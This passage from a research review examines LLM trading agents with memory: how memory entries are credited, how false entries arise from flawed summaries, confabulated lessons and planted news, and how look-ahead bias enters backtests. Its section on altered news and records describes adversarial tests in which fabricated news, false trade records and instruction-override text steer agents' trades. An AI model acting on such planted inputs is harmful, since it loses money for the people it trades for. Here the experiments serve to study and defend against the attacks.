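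After ten years of monthly decisions in which memory entries moved a quarter of the portfolio, outcome credit's ranking of the entries had a correlation of 0.08 with their true quality, compared with 0.81 for MemTrial's pooled values. When the entries moved half the portfolio, the correlation for outcome credit rose to 0.29.

Across the five main versions of this test, MemTrial earned 0.87% a month, against 0.78% for the best learning agent. When the entries carried no signal, the trust test passed on only 2% to 3% of decisions, so the agent mostly ignored its memory, as it should have. When they did carry a signal, the trust test was slow to detect it. With a quarter of the portfolio at stake, MemTrial acted on its values in 12% of decisions in the first year and 91% in the tenth.

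That is slow for planted entries that picked the best of four asset classes at least 70% of the time. A trading agent is unlikely to write anything nearly that good in its notes. Real lessons with a small edge would take much longer to stand out.

### The test almost never passed on real data

On PortBench and InvestorBench, MemTrial acted on its learned values in at most 0.6% of decisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its good results there came almost entirely from staying near 1/N. When they added the same fallback to the other agents, including FinMem, all of them came within 1% of MemTrial on both benchmarks. MemTrial kept a clear lead only in PlantedMem, where the memory entries were informative. Its utility there was 11% higher than that of the next-best agent.

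ClassAlloc was the only real benchmark where the test passed more than rarely, on 15% of decisions. The drafts that passed the test earned 0.05 points a month less than the fallback would have, with a standard error of 0.07. A version of MemTrial that never acted on its values did slightly better than the full version. Using the fallback also lost most of the gain over 1/N that the model's own drafts made on ClassAlloc, although all of that gain came before the model's knowledge cutoff.

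In InvestorBench, the memory entries detectably changed the decision on about 85% of days. But the scores for predicting their next contributions averaged −0.07, so the lessons that had helped on past days were no more likely than the others to help the next day.

A likely reason is that comparing drafts removes the market move they share but keeps the effect of whatever the lesson made the agent buy. A lesson that moves money into Microsoft contributes positively when Microsoft does better than the assets it replaced, and negatively when it does worse. The cautious lesson from the two-month example contributed −0.3 points in a rising market and +0.4 in a falling one. After a year of rising prices, its estimated value would still be negative on the first day of a crash.

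Wu and colleagues conclude that gains from memory on real markets remain to be shown. Their experiments support the narrower claim that measuring contributions identifies good entries when they exist, and that a strict test prevents the agent from acting on values that have not predicted anything. The eight drafts cost about five cents per decision on PortBench and half a cent on InvestorBench, so the expense is unlikely to be an obstacle.

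### Would a longer record repair outcome credit?

Outcome credit takes even less computation, but the effects of good and bad markets cancel out very slowly, even in the best case. Suppose monthly market returns have a standard deviation of 4% and a lesson's true effect is 0.2 points per use. After $n$ monthly uses, the standard error of its average credit is $4/\sqrt{n}$ points. Reducing that to 0.1, half the size of the effect, takes 1,600 monthly uses, or about 133 years. If measured contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same precision takes 25 uses.

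This calculation assumes that the software retrieves every lesson equally often in good and bad markets. In practice it retrieves lessons that resemble the current situation, so a lesson from a rally comes up mainly in other rallies and gets credit for their gains. More data reduces the noise in the credit estimates but not this bias. Retrieval in PlantedMem works this way, which is why ten years of decisions improved outcome credit so little there.

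Behnam and Wang (2026) prove in *Causal Memory Policy* that if a search rule never retrieves an entry, no number of recorded decisions can show what the entry would have contributed. The usual calculations give such an entry a value near zero, the same as a useless one, so software that deletes low-value entries may remove something valuable. On two tests of memory in long conversations, the search missed 54% and 67% of the memories that a correct answer required.

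They address this by reserving a few places in the prompt for entries drawn at random with known probabilities. The chance that a needed memory ranked above an unneeded one rose from 54%, barely better than a coin flip, to 66%. MemTrial does not fully solve this problem, because it experiments only on the four entries that the similarity search returns. A trading agent could add random entries at little risk by trying them in drafts that it never carries out.

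### Would market-adjusted returns repair it?

Subtracting the market's return from each result seems like a more direct fix, and it works well in the two-month example. The adjusted credits are 3.8 − 4 = −0.2 in the rising month and −4.6 + 5 = +0.4 in the falling month, close to the true contributions of −0.3 and +0.4. This is because the agent would have roughly matched the market without the lesson.

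The adjustment fails when the model has strong priors. All eight MemTrial drafts, including the one without lessons, trailed 1/N in April 2022 and beat it in September.

| | 1/N result | Average with the lesson | Market-adjusted credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 lesson, April 2022 | −3.83% | −5.36% | −1.53 | +0.12 |
| 2017 lesson, September 2022 | −6.06% | −5.01% | +1.05 | −0.21 |

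The adjusted credit is negative for a lesson that helped and positive for one that hurt. The adjustment removes the market's move, but the credit still reflects everything else that influenced the model's decision, such as its preference for equities in April and for cash and bonds in September.

A regression can improve on outcome credit by estimating each entry's effect from many past decisions while controlling for the market. Wu and colleagues tested a method that regressed each decision's utility on the entries in the prompt and the 1/N result on that date, and sometimes tried a random pair of entries to gain information. In PlantedMem, it closed about a third of the gap between choosing entries by outcome credit and choosing them by contribution. On the three real benchmarks, it did not consistently beat the same model without memory.

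More thorough adjustments exist, but they don't solve the problem of small samples. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) separated the daily returns of 91 agent runs into a part explained by exposure to four factors (the overall market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners) and a remainder called alpha, which measures skill at choosing investments. In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78% of the return. After one year of trading, alpha still had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. Distinguishing a real edge of 2 points a year from zero would require a standard error of about 1, and therefore roughly 52 years of trading. That much trading would be needed to judge the agent as a whole, before dividing the credit among its memories.

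## False entries: bad summaries, invented lessons and planted news

Outcome credit and measured contributions both score an entry by what happened after the model read it, not by whether it is true. A false entry is one that was already wrong when the software stored it. This excludes entries that were accurate at first and later went out of date, such as the headline about Tesla's "imminent" results or a lesson that held until the market regime changed.

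False entries have three sources. The model may drop a condition or change a figure when it summarizes a document. It may misjudge why a trade made or lost money and save that explanation as a lesson. Or the text it reads may already be wrong, because a reporter made a mistake or someone planted a story to move the price, and then even an accurate summary creates a false entry.

An error in the memory store can affect trades every day, while an error in a single answer affects only one. The result of each trade the stored error influences also becomes evidence for new lessons. In a rising market, those results will seem to confirm a false entry as readily as a true one. Du calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory and gives the example of an agent wrongly concluding that a software service always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that setting and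 never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Summaries that change the decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often reading a summary instead of the full document leads to a different judgment. They used 300 management discussion sections from 10-Q reports and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies. One model compressed each text to 4–5% of its length. Two others read either the full text or the summary and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish.

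When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries, the judgment changed for 31.5% of the report sections and 24.9% of the calls. Some of this is noise, but the judging models changed only 7.0% and 5.7% of their judgments when they reread the full text.

Missing caveats were one cause of the changed judgments. Caveats, which are facts that qualify a headline result, such as comparisons and offsetting costs, made up 25% of the facts in the report sections but 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring them brought back the original judgment in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the researchers added the same number of other facts. Prompting the model to keep caveats lowered the share of changed judgments to 21.2% for reports and 22.1% for calls.

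A summary like this may contain no false sentences. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in financial summaries into ten types, including wrong numbers, swapped names, lost negations, invented causes and omitted qualifiers. Comparing each sentence with the source would catch most of these, but not omitted qualifiers. The experiment compared summaries with documents, not with later share prices, so it doesn't show that changed judgments were worse.

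FinMem depends on summaries of the same kind of report, and the model may rewrite a fact again when it explains a trade and when it reflects on that trade. Du warns that rare details tend to disappear after a few such rewrites. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests each step of conversational memory systems, found that errors accumulate and grow as a system extracts memories, updates them and uses them to answer questions.

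### One wrong figure over eight weeks

Suppose a company earned $0.52 a share when analysts had expected $0.60, and the model's summary of the news swaps the two numbers. The memory store now contains a report that the company beat expectations. The table shows what happens to this entry under FinMem's published rules, assuming it starts with an importance of 40, the whole market rises that week, and the software promotes the entry to the intermediate layer after a week.

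| Day | Event | Importance of the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software stores the summary in the shallow layer | 40 |
| 1 | The model cites it and buys; the shares rise, and the entry earns a 5-point bonus | 41 |
| 4 | A second profitable purchase earns another bonus | 35 |
| 7 | The software promotes the entry | 25 |
| 14 | The company files its 10-Q, which contains the correct figure | 20 |
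| 56 | The entry falls below the threshold of 5, and the software deletes it | under 5 |

Without the bonuses and the promotion, the entry would have lasted 20 days. Promotion also makes it more likely to appear in the prompt. The shallow layer may contain dozens of headlines for five places, while the intermediate layer usually has one quarterly report and whatever else the software has promoted. The false figure could therefore appear in almost every prompt for seven weeks.

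From day 14 the prompt may contain both figures. The model might detect the conflict and use the figure from the filing. But this does not delete the false entry, so the model would have to detect the conflict again each day.

The reflections last even longer. Because they overlap, several can mention the purchase on day 1, perhaps with the lesson that buying after strong earnings pays off. A reflection that starts at 80 stays in the deep layer for about 230 days, so deleting the false figure on day 56 would leave the reflections based on it in place for almost six more months. In a falling market, the false entry would have earned no bonus and disappeared sooner. The model might then have drawn a different lesson from the same false earnings, that good earnings do not protect this stock.

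### Wrong diagnoses that stay in memory

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use the term "memory confabulation" for false diagnoses that an agent stores. The term comes from psychology, where confabulation means mistaking something imagined for something observed. They examined old logs of Reflexion, an agent that learns from its own written critiques. The logs cover 134 household tasks with up to 15 attempts each, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model.

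The agent needed at least one critique in 50 of the tasks. In 16 of those, its memory froze, meaning that at least half of the critiques after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. Dixit and colleagues counted a critique as false if it did not name the task's object. By this measure, all 121 critiques in those 16 tasks were false. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 critiques were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the prompt included the correct task at every attempt.

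The measure is crude because a critique can name the right object but misdiagnose the failure, or give useful advice about where to search without naming the object.

Frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, against 1.5 for the rest, but they may have been harder. To test this, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each, so the notes had clearly been harmful there. The agent did not complete the other 14 within its limit of ten attempts.

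The comparison for those 14 is inconsistent. Dixit and colleagues write that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their results show that it solved 12 of them within nine. If the results are right, the agent solved ten tasks with false notes and later failed the same ten without them. The study is good evidence that false diagnoses persist, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they do.

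In their remedy, ordinary software finds the failed actions in the log and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its critique, so the model does less of the diagnosis itself. The model then named the right object in 86% of its critiques, up from 0%, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object every time without this help but solved only two tasks, so accurate notes did not make up for its inability to do the others.

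Dixit and colleagues attribute frozen memory to feedback that reports only success or failure. Memory froze in 55 of 67 simulated shopping tasks with such feedback, but in only 4 of 23 programming tasks, where the tests showed the agent which case had failed. A trading result also gives the size of the gain or loss, but a 2% loss does not show which part of the agent's reasoning was wrong, or whether any of it was.

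### Lessons with links to their evidence

One remedy is to store each lesson with the events that produced it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, first studied 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A second model judged that 52% of the failures came from an entry the agent had followed. In 70 cases the entry was wrong. In the others the agent applied a valid lesson in the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one.

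WikiTrace links every lesson to a summary and the full record of the attempt behind it. The prompt tells the agent to open these records when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. Its tests covered eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting and customer service. The last column of the table shows how often the agent failed tasks that it had solved in most of its earlier runs without memory.

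| | Average score | Failures on tasks solved before |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% reflects how much an agent varies from run to run even without memory. The links cut failures by about a third compared with the lessons alone. They reduced failures caused by lessons that were wrong or applied outside their scope from 26 to 13, but raised the cost per task by 17%.

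Both of these studies lie outside finance, where links would probably help with some false entries more than others. A link from the swapped earnings figure would lead to the original story, where the model could correct the mistake in one step. A link from the lesson "buy after strong earnings" would lead to a few profitable trades, which cannot show whether the earnings caused the profit. A link from an entry based on a planted story would lead back to that same story. Lee, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a link lets an agent check a lesson but does not verify it.

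### Altered news and altered records

Experiments on trading agents have mostly altered what the agent reads on the day. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, ran two kinds of agent through one October of US market data, with $5,000, about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index and no trading costs. In the flexible agent the model chooses its own steps, while the fixed agent always follows the same sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers altered one input at a time:

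| Alteration | Flexible agent: unaltered | Altered | Fixed agent: unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 11.59% | 5.26% | – | 5.83% |
| False trades added to the stored position file | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Wrong current holdings shown to the agent | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

Fake news cut the flexible agent's return by more than half, and false trade records cut it by about three quarters. Yan and colleagues describe the fixed agent's 5.83% return under fake news as close to its normal result, but in their other tests it earned less than 1% with unaltered inputs, so the fake news may have raised its return by luck.

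The last row shows how much the direction of an error can matter. The software wrongly showed the flexible agent that it owned none of one stock, so it kept buying, and the price happened to rise. It showed the fixed agent shares that it had already sold, so the agent kept selling until it had a huge short position in a rising market. This supports the advice of Xia and colleagues to keep positions in a record that the model cannot change, although here even the displayed copy of the record was wrong. The test covers only one month and gives a single figure for each return, with no measure of how much runs vary.

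Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini fabricated market information about 15 US stocks, and its individual decisions changed in 62% of cases. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed them in only 14%. This makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news, so a false report can change its decision without breaking any of its rules. A newer reasoning model, GPT-5, changed its decision in 45% of a smaller set of cases.

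The effect on profits was much less clear than the effect on decisions. A single fabricated item made little difference over two months. When the researchers repeated the false information throughout the period, positive stories left a $10,000 account $1,309 better off on average, because they pushed the agent into a rising market. Negative stories left it $309 worse off. Over so short a period, how much the changed decisions gained or lost depended on the market.

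The review *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes two more experiments. In one, altering a single day's headlines lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. In the other, 69% of fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

None of these experiments planted an entry in a layered memory of news and lessons and followed it for months, so it is unknown how much extra harm storing a false entry does in trading. Wang and Saxena (2026) warn in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that such harm would build up as the agent learns from its own trades, and that its losses would look like ordinary market noise.

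### When several models agree

Another defense is to ask several models and trust what they agree on. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, argue that trading agents treat everything they retrieve as equally reliable, whereas the 19 people they observed gave most weight to price trends and company accounts and least to news and social media. In their system, several models collect reports independently. The software breaks the reports into single claims and scores how well two claims match:

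$$s = \lambda\, s_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-|x-x'|/\sigma}$$

Here $s_{\text{meaning}}$ is the cosine similarity of the two claims, $x$ and $x'$ are the numbers in them, and $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are settings. Claims that match closely enough form a group. The group's score rises with the share of reports that contain the claim and with how closely the claims match.

Suppose two models correctly report earnings of $0.52 a share and a third reports $0.60, in wording with a similarity of 0.95. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $\sigma$ = 0.04, the two correct claims have a match score of 0.98 with each other, but the wrong one scores only 0.54 against either. A threshold of 0.8 would put the wrong claim in a group by itself, supported by one report in three, and the software would give it less weight.

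Li, Gonsalves and colleagues tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia. In the first quarter of 2024, adding the agreement step raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%, but it also raised the maximum drawdown from about 3% to 8%. In a second test, the system made daily decisions from 1 January to 18 February 2026 and again compared well with single models and simple trading rules. Three large technology stocks over two short periods are thin evidence. The tests compared returns and the consistency of decisions in ordinary markets, and did not test resistance to false reports.

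Checking that models agree should work well against a mistake by one of them. If each of three models misreads a figure 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will misread it only about 0.7% of the time. This doesn't hold if the mistake comes from something they share. Three models that read the same planted story will all report accurately what it says, so they will agree even though the story is false.

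Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured the problem on 15,600 annual reports. Four models looked for debt covenants, which are conditions a borrower has to meet, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. They read the same selected passages, typically about 12% of each document. Gun then used other models to read a sample of the filings in full. When all four models had found a numerical limit, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. When all four had found none, about 5% of the filings did contain one. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as which passages the software had selected. Unanimous agreement was therefore good evidence that a limit was present but weaker evidence that none was.

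Scoring by agreement can also discard correct evidence, because when one outlet breaks an accurate story, the first model to find it will be in the minority. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their scoring, especially in markets that move quickly or get little coverage.

The effect of fabricated reports also depends on how the agents work together. When Wang and Saxena had several agents debate the reports, the decision still changed in 74% of cases, compared with only 9% when specialist agents reported to one agent that made the final decision. That result covers eight stocks and one older model, and the specialists all read the same news, so it shows that a cautious final step can block a bad trade, but not that the agents recognized the false report.

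Checking a claim against an independent source is more reliable. Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs, including FinMem, and found none that both traced where a report came from and cross-checked it against other sources before trading. They also tested three recent models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold their entire position after reading the fake press release that cut the chip company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

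Ordinary software could check an earnings figure against the company's accounts before saving the entry, because US companies file their accounts in a machine-readable form. A report that a chief executive has resigned is harder to check, because the company usually has four business days to file an official notice. An agent that waits for the notice avoids the hoax but loses much of the advantage of reading the news quickly.

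## Knowledge of the future: leaks through the model and through the memory

Look-ahead bias can make a bad LLM trading agent look good in a backtest by giving it information from after the simulated day. The agent's memory may contain text or price labels from after that day, or the model may recall from its training text how prices moved. Careful programming can prevent leaks through the memory. Leaks through the model are much harder to stop, because nobody can simply delete specific events, such as Tesla's price moves in December 2022, from its weights.

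### When an entry becomes available

Suppose a carmaker announces a recall on Monday 6 May, and its shares fall 5% between Monday's close and Tuesday's. On Tuesday evening the model writes the lesson "Recalls of this size lower the share price by about 5%". Because the lesson is about Monday's news, the software might file it under Monday. When the backtest replays Monday, the agent would then retrieve the lesson, sell at the close and earn the 5%.

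To prevent this, the software should give each entry an availability time, which is the latest time at which any of its ingredients became public:

$$t_{\text{available}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

Here $t_i$ is when ingredient $i$, such as a price or another entry, became public. The software may retrieve the entry only for decisions after $t_{\text{available}}$. It therefore cannot retrieve the lesson about the recall, or any reflection that draws on it, until after Tuesday's close. It can still use Monday's date to calculate the lesson's recency.

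The table shows four ways to break this rule, using an invented company.

| Entry | Date on the entry | Available from | What the simulated agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson explaining the recall by Tuesday's close | 6 May | 7 May, after the close | On Monday it knows that the shares will fall |
| Quarterly earnings, later corrected from $0.52 to $0.41 a share | 8 May, the original filing | 14 August, the amended filing | It trades for three months on a figure that no investor had |
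| News story stored with a date but no hour | 15 May | 15 May, 6 p.m. | It reads the evening's news before trading at the 4 p.m. close |
| Summary of an old article about a supplier, written a year later | 22 April | The day the model wrote it | The summary stresses the supplier's debts because the supplier has since gone bankrupt |

The second error occurs when a data provider overwrites the old figure instead of keeping both versions. The third could affect FinMem, which earns the price change from one day's close to the next. Tesla, for example, released its results on 19 October 2022 after the market closed. If the software let the agent read everything dated 19 October before that day's trade, the agent would profit from a reaction that came on 20 October. Yu and colleagues describe the news layer as updated daily, which doesn't show how the software treats evening news.

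Even rare leaks can produce large returns. In FinMem's main test, Tesla's daily returns had a standard deviation of 4.4%, which corresponds to an average move of about 3.5% up or down if returns follow a normal distribution. An agent that knew the next day's direction on one day in ten and guessed on the others would make about 13 informed trades over the test's 127 trading days. Those trades would earn about 45% on the summed measure, compared with FinMem's 61.8%. Nothing suggests that FinMem had such a leak, but misdating a few entries could produce most of a return that large.

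Wu and colleagues apply the rule in their ClassAlloc benchmark. The agent holds each portfolio for 20 trading days, and the software releases the result to every learning method only after those days have passed. The outcome of a decision in early September therefore can't affect any decision before October's.

### The boundary between training and testing

During training, FinMem's prompt deliberately reveals the next day's price direction. This is harmless as long as training trades don't count toward the results and the labels stop before the test. The last training day was 5 October 2022, and its label compares that day's close with the close on 6 October. The first test trade, on 6 October, earns the change between that close and the next one, so the last label contains no information about the first test return. During the test, the prompt contains only past returns, and the extended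 reflections cover past days. Apart from the uncertainty about evening news, the published design prevents leaks through memory.

FinAgent needs more care at the boundary between training and test. Its low-level reflection explains price changes over short, medium and long periods before and after a given day, so a lesson becomes available only when the longest period after that day has ended. If that period were ten trading days, a lesson about 31 May 2023 would contain prices up to 14 June, although the test began on 1 June. The software would have to hold back lessons from the last two weeks of training until their periods had ended, or the test would have to start later. The high-level reflection needs the same treatment, because Zhang and colleagues base it on the results of past trades, and the model cannot label a trade right or wrong until its result is known.

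### Returns on either side of the cutoff

Correct dates in the memory don't remove what the model already knows from training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this knowledge by running the same agents on market periods before and after a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The agents were FinMem, FinAgent, FinCon, QuantAgent and TradingAgents, a system that imitates the roles in a trading firm. All five ran on GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. They traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, when the market gained 13.8%, and in the last two quarters of 2024, when it gained 13.4%.

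In the later period, total returns for all five agents fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem), and Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%. These are relative drops, so a return of 40% in 2021 and 11.3% in 2024 would be a 72% drop.

A relative drop does not necessarily mean the later result was poor, since an agent that went from 40% to 20% would still have beaten the market. Li, Zeng and colleagues write that returns collapse to a "statistical zero" once the model can no longer see the future, but another of their tests contradicts this. From July 2024 to June 2025, entirely after the cutoff, TradingAgents beat buy and hold on all six assets, though FinMem trailed it on Apple, Tesla and the Chinese companies BYD and Tencent.

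The comparison also covers only one period on each side. Two half-years with the same total gain can differ in which stocks rose and how sharply prices fell. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that LLM strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. An agent with those habits could do worse in a more volatile half-year without having lost any knowledge.

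Testing a second model would help separate these explanations. If a model trained on text up to 2025 also did much worse in late 2024 than in 2021, the cause would probably be the market, since its training text would cover both periods.

### Do the agents use what they remember?

In another experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the inputs on 30 dates for each of ten large US stocks between January 2022 and June 2023, and counted how often each agent's prediction stayed the same. For Nvidia's results on 25 May 2022, for example, they replaced revenue of $8.29 billion with a disappointing $7.64 billion and left the price data unchanged. FinMem kept 82% of its predictions, the highest share of the five agents, and TradingAgents kept 69%, the lowest. The researchers conclude that the agents recite memorized patterns.

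An agent can still keep its prediction for reasons other than knowledge of the future. Suppose it answers "Buy" 80% of the time and "Sell" and "Hold" 10% each. Two independent answers from this agent would match 66% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. FinMem also reads up to fifteen stored entries before each decision. If the researchers altered only the day's inputs, the older entries would have kept pushing the model towards its original answer, which would be ordinary use of memory.

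Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would also help here, because an agent that kept 82% of its predictions on those dates could not be reciting them from its training data. A larger version of the experiment, with 50 altered scenarios for each of six assets, again used only dates before the cutoff.

The evidence that the models know past prices is stronger. Li, Zeng and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about events between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on prices, 90% on trends lasting weeks or months and 93% on how prices reacted to events. Guessing can't explain 85% on exact prices, even though the marking was sometimes generous. Asked which S&P 500 stock rose most on 16 June 2022, for example, GPT-4o named Walmart. The correct answer was Newmont, but GPT-4o received full marks because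 the marking accepted stocks with nearly the same return.

They also showed that adding such knowledge to a model improves its backtest. They fine-tuned two small open models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which that data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% in relative terms. The experiment isolates the cause, but the effect is probably weaker in general-purpose models, which are trained on far more varied text.

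### Did FinMem's model know its test period?

The model in FinMem's main test had almost certainly seen data from the test period during training. The test ran from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023 on GPT-4 Turbo. When OpenAI introduced that model in November 2023, it gave the knowledge cutoff as April 2023, so the training data covered nearly the whole test period. The quiz in *Profit Mirage* also covers the whole period. One sample question asks for Microsoft's highest price on 8 November 2022, during FinMem's test on Microsoft. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered $243.90, and the correct figure was $243.74.

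It is less clear that FinMem's profits came from this knowledge. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent on several models in a shorter Tesla test, from June to December 2022. It earned 54.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 62.6% with the original GPT-4, whose training data mostly ends in September 2021 and which could hardly have known about Tesla's slide in 2022. The test covers only one falling stock, where a bias towards selling is profitable, but a return of this size evidently does not require knowledge of the future.

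The comparison with FinMem's conventional rivals remains unequal. Yu and colleagues trained three algorithms on numerical data from 2012 to 5 October 2022, so those algorithms had no information about what came next. On Tesla, the best of the three earned 33.3%, against FinMem's 61.8%. Some of that gap may reflect better use of the news and some may reflect recall of what happened, but the returns alone don't show how much each contributed.

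### Trading through written code

In FactFin, the remedy that Li, Zeng and colleagues propose, the model does not make the daily decision but writes a program that turns prices, market indicators and numerical news scores into "buy", "sell" or "hold". A search procedure requests variations on the program and keeps the ones that score well on past data. A simulator then alters that data, and FactFin favors programs whose decisions change in response. The program can use knowledge of how Tesla's shares moved only if the model writes that knowledge into the code.

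From July 2024 to June 2025, FactFin beat nine other systems on all six assets. It earned 36.7% on Apple, where buy and hold lost 3.4%, and 165% on Tesla, where buy and hold earned 57.9%. When the data were altered, 24% to 34% of FactFin's predictions stayed the same, compared with at least 64% for the other systems.

An agent that picked one of the three actions at random would keep only about a third of its predictions, so a low share doesn't show that an agent reacts sensibly to the data. The returns are better evidence because they come from after GPT-4o's cutoff, but they depend on the data that the search used to choose among programs. The description of the algorithm gives no dates for that data. If it overlapped with the test year, FactFin would have its own look-ahead bias.

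### Six models and their cutoffs

The ClassAlloc tests come closer to the comparison that *Profit Mirage* lacks, because Wu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on several models with different knowledge cutoffs. To measure recall, they gave each model only a date and asked for the return of each asset class over the next 20 trading days. Recall in the table is the correlation between those answers and the real returns for dates before the cutoff. After the cutoff, the correlation was between −0.16 and 0.09 for all six models, so their answers were almost unrelated to the real returns. The last two columns show each model's lead over the 1/N portfolio when the model ran without a memory store, in percentage points of utility a month.

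| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Recall before the cutoff | Lead over 1/N before | Lead over 1/N after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.21 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | June 2024 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | May 2024 | 0.22 | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | 0.40 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 0.63 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.27 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

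Five of the six models were ahead of the passive 1/N portfolio before their cutoff, and five were behind it afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, for three reasons. For GPT-4.1-mini, a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance about 36% of the time. The months after the cutoffs also overlap heavily, so five models falling behind is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Finally, GPT-4.1-mini's utility rose after its cutoff, from 0.64% to 0.71% a month, and it fell behind only because the utility of 1/N rose more, from 0.55% to 0.79%.

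Higher recall also did not mean a larger lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled by far the most but gained almost nothing from it, while GPT-5-mini had the largest lead with about a third of Gemini's recall.

Wu and colleagues then removed every calendar date from the prompts and stored lessons and repeated the test with two models. If the models had been using the dates to recall what happened next, their lead over 1/N before the cutoff should have shrunk. Without dates, GPT-4.1-mini's lead was 0.13 points a month, compared with 0.08 with them, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.14, compared with 0.16. Both still trailed 1/N after the cutoff. So the advantage before the cutoff does not depend on being told the date.

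Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may recognize a period from the returns in the prompt, as many investors would recognize the spring of 2020 from a crash followed by a fast recovery. Or the models' usual portfolios may have happened to suit the markets of 2020 to 2024, in which case there was no leak to remove.

### Chinese stocks without names or dates

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid more from their agents. The agents trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China, and receive only prices, trading volumes and quantities calculated from them, with no news or company accounts. Software replaces each stock's code with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When the model asks about an alias, the software looks up the real stock and puts the alias back before returning the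 data. The aliases stay the same within a run and change between runs.

When the model could see real codes, its reasons included facts that the data could not have supplied. It bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and justified buying a chipmaker partly by a jump in its price on 18 October. With names and dates hidden, the same model wrote only about recent returns, volatility and losses. Hiding only the dates left the remarks about brands and industries in place, while hiding only the codes removed most of them. A company's identity seems to trigger more recall than the date does, which may also help explain why removing dates changed so little in ClassAlloc.

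Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise by giving ten leading models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asking them to identify both. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for five random guesses among 300 stocks. No model named both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, though the result for the stock alone suggests that the masked data still contains some clues to its identity.

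Hiding names and dates changed the returns much less than it changed the model's reasons. The comparison used one model, Step-3.5-Flash, in ten periods of about 43 trading days each. Only the last period fell entirely after the model's cutoff.

| Information available to the model | Median return, real names and dates | Median return, both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the model requests itself | −2.11% | −1.83% |
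| A prepared table of candidate stocks | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Stock codes and account details only | −0.16% | 0.00% |

In the last row, the model traded on the companies' names alone and lost a little, and it stayed in cash when it saw only aliases. If it had remembered how these stocks moved, it should have made money with the names visible. At least for this model, memory of the companies led to trades but did not help predict prices. Zhu and colleagues did not run the other nine models with names visible, so the result may not hold for models that recall more.

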